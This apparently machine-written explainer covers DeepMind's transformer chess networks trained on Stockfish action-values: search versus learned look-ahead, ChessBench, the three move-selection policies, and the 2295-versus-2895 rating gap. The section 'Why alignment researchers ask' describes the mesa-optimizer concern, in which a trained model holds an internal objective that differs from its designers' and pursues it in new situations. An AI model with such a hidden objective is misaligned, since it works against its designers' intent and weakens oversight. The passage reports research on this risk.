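# Chess transformers that play near grandmaster level without explicit search

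## Search in chess engines and the question the network raises

Chess engines are programs that choose moves in a game of chess, and for decades nearly all strong ones have worked by search. They generate positions that could arise from the current one, estimate how good each is, and pick the move that holds up best against good replies. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the score that the engine Stockfish 16 assigns to each legal move. The network uses no tree search when choosing a move, yet the largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

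Psychologists long ago asked a similar question about human masters. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on a chess program guided by human move choices, cites the classic studies. Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players do, and William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the masters' advantage to perception, which helps them find the right moves to consider. Researchers can inspect and alter every number involved in a neural network's decision, so they can investigate whether strong play needs no search or whether the network has learned to do some search internally.

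### Game trees and minimax

A game tree shows the possible continuations from a given position, which is the root of the tree. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, which branches again for each of the opponent's replies. A move by one player is called a half-move, or ply. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the tree has roughly 900 positions after two half-moves and 729 million after six. Engines stop searching well before the end of the game and apply an evaluation, an estimate of the likely result, to the positions they reach.

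Minimax is the rule that carries those estimates back up to the root. Suppose White has two moves and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation gives White's chance of winning, in percent, after each pair of moves:

| White plays | After Black's reply 1 | After Black's reply 2 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Knight move | 50 | 45 | 45 |

Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so the rook move is worth 30 and the knight move 45. White plays the knight move, even though the rook move has a higher best case and average (60 against 47.5). The knight move followed by the reply worth 45 is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

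Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has scored the knight move at 45, it can abandon the rook move as soon as it finds the reply worth 30, because Black's other replies cannot raise the rook move's value above 30.

Real engines add a good deal to this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the Stockfish of that time. It searched promising lines more deeply than unpromising ones, and it played out pending captures and checks before evaluating a position, since a piece count halfway through a queen exchange means very little. Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997, had a very similar design.

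### Monte Carlo tree search

The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that dropped both alpha-beta and the handcrafted evaluation. For any position, its neural network produces a policy output, which assigns a probability to each move, and a value output, which estimates the expected result. Researchers often refer to a policy network and a value network even when the two share most of their layers.

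Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these outputs to decide which part of the tree to grow. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, favouring moves with a high average value so far, a high policy probability and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in the average for each move on the path. After a set number of simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training), the program chooses a move based on how many visits each has received. In a match it plays the most visited move.

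The average can come close to the minimax value because the search visits stronger replies more often. If ten simulations try the rook move and nine of them continue with Black's stronger reply, the average is (90 + 9 × 30) / 10 = 36, close to the minimax value of 30. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging also suits neural networks, whose individual evaluations contain errors. Over a large subtree these errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest ones up to the root. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and it lost none of their 100 games.

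In training, the search teaches the network. AlphaZero plays itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The vector π holds the move probabilities that the search derived from its visit counts, and p holds the policy's probabilities. The middle term moves p towards π, so a single run of the network comes to approximate a result that originally took hundreds of runs. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine with the same design. "Leela's network" refers to its policy and value network alone, without MCTS.

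### Elo ratings

Chess organisations and websites express playing strength on the Elo scale. The scale turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives about 0.76. The formula uses only rating differences. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, notes that if every player improved by the same amount, these differences would not change.

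A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on one list of computer engines in April 2026. The 208-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 0.77 for Stockfish against Leela. The DeepMind network's rating of 2895 can't be compared with either figure in this way, because it comes from games against people on Lichess.

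### A fixed stack of layers

A transformer splits its input into units called tokens and keeps a list of numbers, the activations, for each one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes Leela's network as having one token for each of the 64 squares. DeepMind's network uses the characters of a written description of the position as its tokens.

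The activations pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token gather information from the others, using weights that the network computes for each input. For example, the activations on a king's square can take in information from a distant rook's square. The layer then transforms each token's activations separately. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

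The version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, and the largest DeepMind network has 16. A search program can examine more positions the longer it runs, but because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass takes the same number of steps for simple and complicated positions alike. Each layer processes all the network's tokens at once, though, so even a small number of layers can do many calculations in parallel.

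### Four meanings of search

Discussions of these networks often confuse four different things, which a puzzle from Jenner and colleagues helps to distinguish. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third half-move of the line.

Explicit search is search performed by a program outside the network. In this example, the program would move the knight to g6 on its own copy of the board, generate Black's capture and then White's rook move, and find the mate. Alpha-beta and MCTS are both forms of explicit search, and "searchless" play means play without explicit search.

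Trying each legal move once is a much smaller operation. The DeepMind program uses the network to score each legal move, including the knight move, and plays the one with the highest score. It never generates a reply. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a variant that generates the position after each legal move and has the network evaluate it, which could fairly be called a search one half-move deep. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) groups this kind of lookup with searchless play. That is reasonable because no program outside the network considers what happens two half-moves later, so the mate would have to be found through the network's own scores.

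Look-ahead takes place inside the forward pass. The network would contain a representation of the coming rook move to h4, which would help raise the score of the knight move now. The calculation could run in either direction. In episode 38.3 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Erik Jenner says a model could start from a desirable checkmate and prepare for it, or it could take each candidate move and consider good ways to follow it up. His team's experiments do not show which of these the network does.

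Internal search means looking ahead along several lines and comparing them. Besides the knight line, the network would represent another, such as a rook sacrifice and what follows from it, and its choice of move would depend on which line came out better. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction between look-ahead and search. They note as a limitation that they examined a single line of play and did not test for such comparisons.

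### Two inferences that fail

A system without a search program may still search inside its network. A forward pass is a long computation, and Ruoss and colleagues point out that transformers may learn to spread the kind of repeated steps that a search performs across their layers. Researchers have found something similar in simpler settings. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela's network, cites work that identified search inside a network trained on a synthetic task, and planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. These findings do not show that a chess network does the same. Answering the question requires evidence from inside the network, or from behaviour that only search, or only its absence, would explain.

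The opposite inference is that the network must have learned to search, because it learned to match scores that Stockfish produces by searching. Ruoss and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They observe that virtually every new game reaches positions absent from the training data, which rules out memorisation, and take this to suggest that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm "can indeed be distilled into large transformers".

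The case against memorisation is sound, but the network could be using any procedure that generalises, and search is only one of those. Stockfish's scores define a function from positions and moves to numbers, and different procedures can compute the same function. For example, one can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in 99 steps, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. In chess, an endgame tablebase stores the best move for every position with up to six, sometimes seven, pieces. Exhaustive analysis produced the tablebase, but a program that uses it only looks up an entry. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general algorithm.

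The policy network in AlphaZero and Leela is also too small to reproduce the search it learns to match. That search ran the whole network up to 800 times, and a single forward pass has no room for 800 copies of the network, so it must compute something much shorter. Miłosz and colleagues describe the output of Leela's policy as a distilled approximation and "not the search itself". The shorter procedure might still be a small search over a few well-chosen lines, or it might not involve future moves at all.

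### Why alignment researchers ask

Much of the interest in this question comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything.

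Training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on. The difference might show only in new circumstances, where the network would competently pursue the wrong goal.

Chess was one of their examples. They guessed that if a straightforward network could learn to play chess well, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search", assuming reasonable limits on computation. The 2024 result is a loose test of their guess, because they had in mind a network that learns from trial and error, whereas DeepMind's learned from Stockfish's scores. An internal search for good chess moves is harmless in itself. Jenner, whose project began partly from these worries, said on AXRP that the project's effect on AI risk was "probably not that amazing", but that general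 methods for telling whether a model plans internally would be useful.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Three accounts of how a strong searchless network chooses moves are worth testing. On the pattern-recognition account, the network responds to features of the present position. It favours the knight move to g6 because a knight, a rook and an exposed king in that arrangement usually mean a win, and it does so without using any representation of the later rook move. On the look-ahead account, the network follows one line of play, or a few, and uses what it finds there. On the internal-search account, it also compares lines, so it can reject an attractive move because one defence refutes it.

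A network could do all of these in different positions, as people do. Jenner and colleagues note that human players judge many positions without calculating, and they claim look-ahead in the network only for certain tactically complex positions. General arguments do not settle whether a network will learn search. Hubinger and colleagues expect that training will tend to produce finely tuned rules of thumb when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it. They also expect search to be harder to learn if the network cannot save intermediate results for later. Both conditions hold for a network that starts afresh at every move. But they also observe that search is a compact strategy that works across an enormous range of chess positions, and that training tends to favour compact solutions.

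Long tactics are the natural place to test whether the network relies on patterns, look-ahead or search. If it relies on patterns, its accuracy should depend mainly on how familiar the arrangement of pieces is, and in rare arrangements it should miss sacrifices whose point appears only several moves later. If it looks ahead, it should manage long lines in which every reply is forced, as in the g6 puzzle, but do worse where the opponent has several reasonable defences. If it searches internally, it should handle such branching better, up to some limit set by the number of layers.

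If accuracy fell as solutions got longer, that would not distinguish the accounts. Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the network finds every move of the solution. A network that found each move 95 percent of the time, independently, would solve 95 percent of puzzles with one move to find and about 81 percent of those with four. Longer combinations are probably also rarer in the training games. Accuracy on the first move of a long line is more informative than the full score, because by the later moves most of the line has already been played.

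Unfamiliar positions should trouble a pattern-recogniser most, because its rules come from the positions it trained on. A search works out an answer for the case at hand. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training can supply P units of optimization in total. Giving the network the ability to do x units of search for itself costs f(x) of them, and the rest must spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

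(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P = 1000 and search uses 200 of that to add 5 units to every situation. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 units for each and a network with search gets 85. With 1000 situations, they get 1 and 5.8. These numbers are only an illustration of why variety favours search.

The prediction is weaker for chess than the model suggests. A search has to propose moves and evaluate the positions at the ends of its lines, and a network would also learn to do both of these in training. An unfamiliar position could make the proposals or evaluations inaccurate, and the result would then be poor even if the internal search worked well. Failure on unfamiliar positions is therefore only weak evidence against search, while success on them would be harder to explain by patterns alone.

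The most direct way to test for look-ahead is to examine the network's activations. If the network uses only features of the present position, information about the 3rd move of a line should have no special role in choosing the 1st. If it looks ahead, the activations must contain that information and the choice must depend on it. Researchers can check whether the information is present by training a probe, a small model that predicts a future move from the activations. But a probe can succeed even if the network doesn't look ahead, because the present position already determines the best continuation and the probe may do part of the work of finding it. A stronger test is to alter the activations and see whether the network's choice changes. Jenner and colleagues report evidence of both kinds for look-ahead in Leela's network. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*,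 a post on the forum LessWrong, is a reply to their work.

Internal search also requires traces of several alternative lines and a choice that responds to all of them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines whether Leela's network considers several lines. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, proposed one such test to Jenner. In a position where White can force mate with either the knight or the rook, and the network prefers the knight, researchers would disrupt the activations that represent the later knight move. A network that compares lines should then switch to the rook.

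## How the network was trained and how it picks a move

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the early version of *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether supervised learning could produce strong play without explicit search. In supervised learning, a network trains on examples that come with answers. Here, each example is a position and one legal move, and the answer is Stockfish's estimate of how good that move is.

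### The ChessBench dataset

The researchers downloaded 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, most of them between people of widely varying strength. They extracted every position and removed duplicates, which left about 530 million.

For each position, the researchers had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move, about 29 on average, for 50 milliseconds each with no depth limit. This produced 15.3 billion labelled pairs of position and move, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,680 days (almost 24 years). The researchers call Stockfish in this role the oracle, though its answers are only quick estimates. Stockfish's cache of earlier results carries over from one move of a position to the next, so the first moves it examines tend to get less accurate scores.

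The human games supply only positions. Stockfish scores every legal move, so the one the player chose gets no special treatment. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the network did not learn by observing the moves of high-level games, contrary to a common impression. Most of the labels describe bad moves, because most legal moves in a typical position are bad, and the values in the dataset cluster towards zero. After labelling, the researchers shuffled all the pairs, so the network was not trained on games in order.

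The first test set consists of another 1,000 labelled games, from March 2023. About 14.7 percent of their positions also occur in the training data, mostly from the first few moves, where players repeat popular openings. A second test set contains 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of their initial positions appear in the training data. The whole collection is called ChessBench. Google DeepMind's code repository, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), provides the action-value data as 2,148 files totalling 1.1 terabytes, along with the weights of three trained networks, so outside researchers can repeat the training or examine the results.

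### From centipawns to a chance of winning

Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +200 means that the player's advantage is worth about two pawns. The researchers converted each score to a percentage with a formula from Lichess, which derived it from real games and uses it to grade the accuracy of players' moves:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

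For +200, the exponent is −0.736 and exp(−0.736) is about 0.479, so the result is 100 / 1.479, or 67.6 percent. A score of zero gives 50 percent even in a drawn position that neither side is likely to win, so the percentage is closer to an expected score than to the probability of winning.

The conversion shrinks differences between positions that are already won. Going from 0 to +200 centipawns adds 17.6 percentage points to the win percentage, while going from +1000 to +1200 adds only 1.3. This makes sense for choosing moves in a balanced game, because a player who is ten pawns ahead gains little from two more. But it also means the labels barely separate a winning move from an even more clearly winning one. In the extreme case, when Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the researchers label the move 100 percent whether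 the mate takes three moves or five.

### Value bins and smoothed labels

The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide, and trained the network to assign a probability to each bin instead of outputting a percentage directly. The 67.6 percent from the example falls in the 87th bin, which runs from 67.19 to 67.97 percent.

The simplest label for this task, called "one-hot", gives the correct bin a probability of 1 and all others 0. The first version of the paper used such labels. They ignore the order of the bins, so a bin next to the correct one counts as just as wrong as a bin far away. The later version uses HL-Gauss labels, which spread some of the probability to neighbouring bins. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) explain the method and report that it raised puzzle accuracy in the same chess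 set-up.

HL-Gauss centres a bell curve on the value from Stockfish and gives each bin the share of the curve's area that lies over it. If y is Stockfish's percentage, and bin i runs from l_i to u_i, the label for that bin is

p_i = Φ((u_i − y)/σ) − Φ((l_i − y)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the area to the left of a point, and σ sets the width of the curve. Farebrother and colleagues use a σ of 0.75 bin widths, which comes to 0.59 percentage points with 128 bins. The label for the +200 example then puts about 49 percent of the probability on the 87th bin, 25 percent on the bin above it and 21 percent on the bin below, with nearly all of the remainder one bin further out on each side. (Ruoss and colleagues print σ as roughly 0.05, but their own formula, 0.75 divided by the number of bins, gives about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which matches the 0.59 points.)

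Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between these labels and its output:

L = −Σ p_i log q_i

The sum runs over all 128 bins, and q_i is the probability that the network gives to bin i. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the label's. With a one-hot label, only the correct bin contributes, so the loss is −log q for that bin, wherever the remaining probability goes. The loss is about 0.7 if q is 0.5 and about 3.0 if q is 0.05. With a smoothed label, the loss is smaller if the remaining probability lies close to the correct bin.

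Both versions of the paper report the Lichess rating of 2895, so the network that earned it probably trained on one-hot labels.

To compare moves, the program needs one number for each. It multiplies the value of each bin, z_i, by the network's probability for that bin and adds up the results. For position s and move a this expected value is

Q̂(s, a) = Σ z_i q_i

The average discards how widely the predicted values are spread. Suppose the network gives a speculative sacrifice an even chance of being worth 90 percent or 10 percent, depending on whether the attack works. Its expected value is 50 percent, the same as for a quiet move that is certain to keep the game level. A search program could follow the attack further to find out which value is right, but this program only compares the averages.

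### What the network receives

The input begins with a FEN string, a standard one-line description of a chess position. It lists the contents of the 64 squares, with a letter for each piece, and then records whose turn it is, which castling moves remain available and whether a pawn can capture en passant. Next comes the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without either. The string ends with the number of the current move.

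FEN strings vary in length, so the researchers pad every field to a fixed size with full stops. This gives 77 characters, each of which is one token, although the fields they list add up to only 76. The move is one more token. In chess, 1,968 moves could ever be legal, counting each combination of starting and finishing square and each choice of piece when a pawn promotes, and each move has its own number.

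The network receives each piece as a letter, with no list of attacked squares, count of material or statement of the rules. It must learn from the labels alone that a rook can attack a king seven squares away. The researchers also never flip the board when Black is to move, so the network has to learn each pattern for both colours.

The network does not receive the earlier moves of the game. This usually doesn't matter, because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. The main exception is the rule that allows a draw when the same position occurs three times. Two games can have identical FEN fields for the board but different histories of repetition, and the network cannot distinguish them.

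### The transformer and its training

The largest network has about 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It has 16 layers with eight attention heads each, and a width of 1024, so it keeps 1024 activations for each token. Each head is a separate attention operation with its own weights. For example, one head could gather information along a file while another links a king to the pieces near it, but training alone determines what each head does. The researchers also trained two smaller networks, with 9 million and 136 million parameters and eight layers each.

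The network's design comes from language models but omits their causal mask, which prevents each token from drawing on later ones. Language models use the mask because they predict each token from the ones before it. In the chess network, every character in the position can draw on every other and on the proposed move, which comes last in the input. The activations for all the squares can therefore change with the move, whereas with a mask only the final token could take it into account. This lets the network use much more of its computation to work out the move's consequences.

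In each training step, the network predicts values for a batch of 4,096 pairs of position and move, and an algorithm called Adam adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The main runs took 10 million steps, or about 41 billion predictions. This equals 2.67 passes through the 15.3 billion labels, so each labelled pair is used only two or three times. Each run used 128 of Google's specialised processors for neural networks.

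### Three policies

A policy is a rule for choosing a move in any position. Ruoss and colleagues built three policies, each using a network trained on a different target. The program outside the network also has a different role in each policy.

The action-value policy is the one behind the headline rating. The program lists the legal moves, runs the network once for each and plays the move with the highest expected value:

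a_AV(s) = argmax_a Q̂(s, a)

The notation argmax_a means "the legal move a that gives the largest value". In a position with 30 legal moves, the network runs 30 times, each time on the same 77 characters with a different final token. It scores each move without any information from the other runs.

For the state-value policy, the network learns to estimate the value of a position for the player whose turn it is, without any move in the input. The program applies the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move, written T(s, a), and runs the network on that. Since it is now the opponent's turn, a low value is good:

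a_SV(s) = argmin_a V̂(T(s, a))

If the network estimates the opponent's chance of winning at 35 percent after a knight move and 60 percent after a rook move, the program plays the knight move. Ruoss and colleagues accept that this step may count as search, and they restrict their claim of playing "without search" to the other two policies.

The third method is behavioural cloning, which means learning to copy another player's choices. The label is Stockfish's preferred move, the one with the highest action-value in the position. The network gives a probability to each of the 1,968 possible moves, and the program plays the most probable legal one:

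a_BC(s) = argmax_a P(a | s)

Only this policy picks a move from a single forward pass.

| Policy | Input to the network | Label in training | Forward passes with 30 legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | Position and one move | Value of that move | 30 |
| State-value | Position after one move | Value of that position | 30 |
| Behavioural cloning | Position | Stockfish's best move | 1 |

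The three policies also get different amounts of information from the same games. A position with 30 legal moves provides 30 labels for the action-value policy, but only one each for the state-value and behavioural-cloning policies. The behavioural-cloning label doesn't show how much better the best move was than the second best. When all three were trained on the same games, the action-value policy was the strongest, and the extra data explains most of its advantage over the state-value policy.

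The choice of policy affects what an internal search would need to do. In the small game tree described earlier, Black's best replies reduce White's winning chances to 30 percent after a rook move and 45 percent after a knight move. An action-value network must output about 30 and 45, and the program outside it compares them and picks the larger. The network's task is the harder one, recognising how much Black's best reply reduces White's chances after each move. A behavioural-cloning network has to do both tasks in one pass, since its output must already favour the knight move. Leela's policy network also outputs a probability for every move in one pass, so findings about how it compares moves may not carry over directly to DeepMind's action-value network, which scores one move at a time.

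All three policies are deterministic, so an opponent who found one winning game could repeat it. For rated games and tournaments, the researchers added some randomness to the first five moves by each side. The program chose each possible move with a probability proportional to exp(Q̂/τ), where the temperature τ was 0.005. If values run from 0 to 1, a move that is one percentage point better than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. The program therefore sometimes plays a good alternative to its top move in the opening, but very rarely picks a clear mistake.

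### Where search enters

Stockfish produced the training labels by explicit search. It spent 50 milliseconds on each move, exploring a tree of replies and further moves, and the result became one number in the dataset.

The label is a single percentage that leaves out the rest of Stockfish's search, including the principal variation, the opponent's best reply and the number of half-moves examined, so the training data contains no examples of how to look ahead. In the puzzle where White plays knight to g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, the label for the knight move is 100 percent, with no information about the rook. If the network represents the rook move when it scores the knight move, it learned to do so because that helped it predict the percentage.

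With the action-value policy, the program does not search during play. It uses the rules of chess to list the legal moves and to check whether a move would repeat a position for the third time, in which case it scores the move as a draw. But it never has the network evaluate the position that follows a move. To score a knight move to g6, the network has to infer from the move's token that the knight will leave its square and attack new ones from g6. With the state-value policy, the program does that small part of the work by putting the knight on g6 before it runs the network.

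In the Lichess games, the program consulted Stockfish only when the network rated several moves as almost certain wins, to help finish the game. This could affect the results of won positions, but it did not help the network reach them.

### Amortized planning

Ruoss and colleagues posted the paper on 7 February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The revised version of 21 October, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is titled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

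Stockfish, the oracle, plans afresh in every position. At 50 milliseconds per legal move, it needs about 1.5 seconds to choose among 30 moves, and most of that work is of no use in the next game. Ruoss and colleagues did a very large amount of this planning once, before training. The network's parameters then had to fit all 15.3 billion results together, and the program uses those parameters whenever it chooses a move. Farebrother and colleagues describe this as amortizing intensive computation through distillation. Amortizing means spreading the computation over many uses, and distillation means training one system to reproduce the outputs of another.

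An opening book also stores the results of earlier analysis, but it is useful only in the positions it contains. Amortized planning depends on generalisation, because the network must use what a new position has in common with those Stockfish labelled to produce a good estimate for it.

The paper's new title is more accurate than the old one. The network does choose its moves "without search", but the phrase can easily suggest that search played no part in the network's strength, when every training label came from a search. "Amortized planning" is a better description because most of the planning verifiably happened while the data was being prepared. Neither title specifies what happens during a forward pass, since pattern recognition and a short internal search would both count as amortization.

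Since the network learns to match the oracle, Ruoss and colleagues thought it unlikely to become much stronger than the oracle. In the conference version, they call the approximation "remarkably good" but conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach. They offer ChessBench as a test for future attempts.

A forward pass has a fixed length, so the network gives an unsound sacrifice the same score no matter how much time remains on the clock, and after the opening the program will repeat a mistake whenever the position recurs. Ruoss and colleagues therefore could not rule out that a persistent opponent would find weaknesses and exploit them reliably.

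## Playing strength against humans, bots and other networks

Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength in a tournament between programs and in Lichess blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes. The network with 270 million parameters ("270M") was rated 2299 against other programs and 2895 against people.

### How the researchers obtained the ratings

The tournament had 11 entrants: DeepMind's three networks, three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela, and two of Stockfish. Each pair played 400 games from a range of standard openings, for a total of 22,000 games. A program called BayesElo calculated ratings from the results. Elo ratings only measure differences between players, so the researchers set the 270M network's rating to 2299, its Lichess rating against bots. Its tournament and Lichess ratings therefore match by construction.

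A bot on Lichess is an account run by a program. The 270M network played 228 games in its run against bots, where under 4.5 percent of its opponents were human. In a separate run, it declined all challenges from bots and played 174 games against people. The run against people took so long that the researchers did it only for this network, the largest.

| Searchless player | Tournament rating | Lichess rating, mostly against bots |
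|---|---|---|
| DeepMind 9M | 2025 ± 18 | 2054 |
| DeepMind 136M | 2259 ± 16 | 2156 |
| DeepMind 270M | 2299 ± 15 | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy network | 1777 ± 25 | – |
| AlphaZero, value network | 1992 ± 19 | – |
| Leela T82, policy network | 2292 ± 16 | 2224 |
| Leela T82, value network | 2418 ± 16 | 2318 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | – | 1755 |

The two columns differ by about 100 points for the 136M network and for Leela's value network. This gap means little, because the opponents were different and some of the Lichess ratings are based on few games (169 for the 136M network and 46 for Leela's value network).

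### The gap between humans and bots

The gap between 2299 and 2895 is much too large to dismiss this way. On a single Elo scale, a player rated 596 points higher than an opponent would score about 97 percent.

The two numbers can't be on the same scale. The oracle, the engine whose scores the network learned to predict, has a Lichess rating of 2713 against bots. If that rating were comparable with the network's 2895, the network would be 182 points stronger than the oracle, but in the tournament it was 412 points weaker.

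Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that people tend to resign when they are clearly losing, whereas bots play on. The network sometimes fails to win from a winning position, so a bot may still draw or even win.

Human resignations probably account for only a small part of the gap. To gain 596 points against the same opponents, a player must raise the ratio of points won to points lost about 31-fold, for example by improving from a 50 percent score to 97 percent. Resignations could make that difference only if the network had reached winning positions in nearly all the games it failed to win. But chess masters recruited to study its games found that most of its losses to bots each resulted from a single tactical blunder. The program also already had some help from Stockfish in finishing won games. Researchers could measure the effect directly by going through the bot games,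 counting a win wherever a human opponent would normally have resigned, and recalculating the rating.

Another explanation is that people and bots form largely separate rating pools. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so few results keep the two sets of ratings comparable. The people who do play bots are also an unusual group. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* points out that Lichess's normal matchmaking never pairs a person with a bot, so someone has to open the list of online bots and send a challenge. One of the DeepMind researchers replied to the post that the opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters, and that many accounts rated around 1500 belonged to much stronger players. If anything, such accounts would have lowered the network's rating, since a strong player loses many points by drawing with an account rated 1500.

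The last explanation is that bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely than people do. The masters described the network's style as aggressive and optimistic. It often gives up material to expose the enemy king, and it prefers moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even when they aren't objectively best. A person with seconds to think may not find the refutation, but a search program usually will. If this is a large part of the gap, no single rating can describe the network's strength, because the Elo formula predicts the score from the rating difference, regardless of the opponent's style.

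Researchers could separate the last two explanations by weakening an ordinary search engine until its rating against bots was also about 2300, then letting it play only people. If its rating rose to about 2900 as well, the separate pools would be responsible. If it rose much less, the difference would come from how the network plays. Ruoss and colleagues did not try this because they considered the discrepancy interesting but not central to their paper, so nobody knows how much of the 596-point difference each explanation accounts for.

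### AlphaZero, Leela and a language model

The tournament gives a better comparison between the network and other searchless players because they all faced the same opponents. A policy network alone chooses moves the same way as DeepMind's behavioural-cloning policy, and a value network alone chooses them the same way as DeepMind's state-value policy.

The 270M network was level with Leela's policy network and 119 Elo points behind Leela's value network, which corresponds to an expected score of about 34 percent. AlphaZero's networks were much weaker. They are also small, with 27.6 million parameters, but DeepMind's 9M network was slightly stronger than AlphaZero's value network with a third as many parameters.

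These differences don't show which training method is best. AlphaZero and Leela learned from games against themselves, and their networks also receive earlier positions from the game. Leela's developers have spent years adapting their networks to chess, whereas Ruoss and colleagues deliberately used a fairly standard transformer.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is an OpenAI language model that learned chess incidentally, from text. It receives the moves of the game so far and predicts the next one. It reached a Lichess rating of 1755 in 181 games, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites a separate estimate of about 1700. That paper treats the model as an anomaly because language models have generally been poor at chess.

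### What kind of network T82 is

Ruoss and colleagues describe Leela's T82 as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring squares at each layer, so information from one corner of the board takes several layers to reach the opposite corner. But researchers who have studied the internals of the network called T82-768x15x24h, including Jenner and colleagues, describe it as a transformer with 15 layers.

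The name T82-768x15x24h suggests that the network is a transformer. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by the Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) team, gives the dimensions of two transformers, BT3 and BT4, whose file names follow the same pattern. BT3-768x15x24h has a width of 768, 15 layers and 24 attention heads, and BT4-1024x15x32h has a width of 1024, 15 layers and 32 heads. By the same pattern, the "24h" in T82's name means 24 attention heads, which a standard convolutional network doesn't have.

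The mistake probably came from Lc0's *Best Networks* download page, which lists every network's width and number of layers under "Filters" and "Blocks". These are terms for convolutional networks, but the page uses them for transformers too. Ruoss and colleagues chose T82 from that page and noted that its architectural details were not available.

The ratings are also consistent with T82 being a transformer like BT3. According to Lc0, BT3's policy is 179 points stronger than that of T78, the team's best convolutional network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a convolutional Leela network that matches T78 in size and computation, and rated its policy at 2096 on a scale that sets DeepMind's 270M network at 2299. T82's policy is rated 2292 on the same scale, which is 196 points above the convolutional network and close to the gap Lc0 reports between BT3 and T78.

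So the tournament compared two transformers, and Leela's lead did not come from an older architecture beating a newer one. Jenner and colleagues found their evidence of look-ahead in a type of network whose policy plays about as well as DeepMind's largest model.

### The Leela team's comparison

Two weeks after the DeepMind paper appeared, Lc0 (2024) compared networks on Lichess puzzles rated 2200 to 2800. The team followed DeepMind's procedure of evaluating the position after every legal move. Its latest networks solved clearly more puzzles than DeepMind's 270M network, and BT4 did so even with its policy alone. T30, an older Leela network with AlphaZero's architecture, did about as well as AlphaZero.

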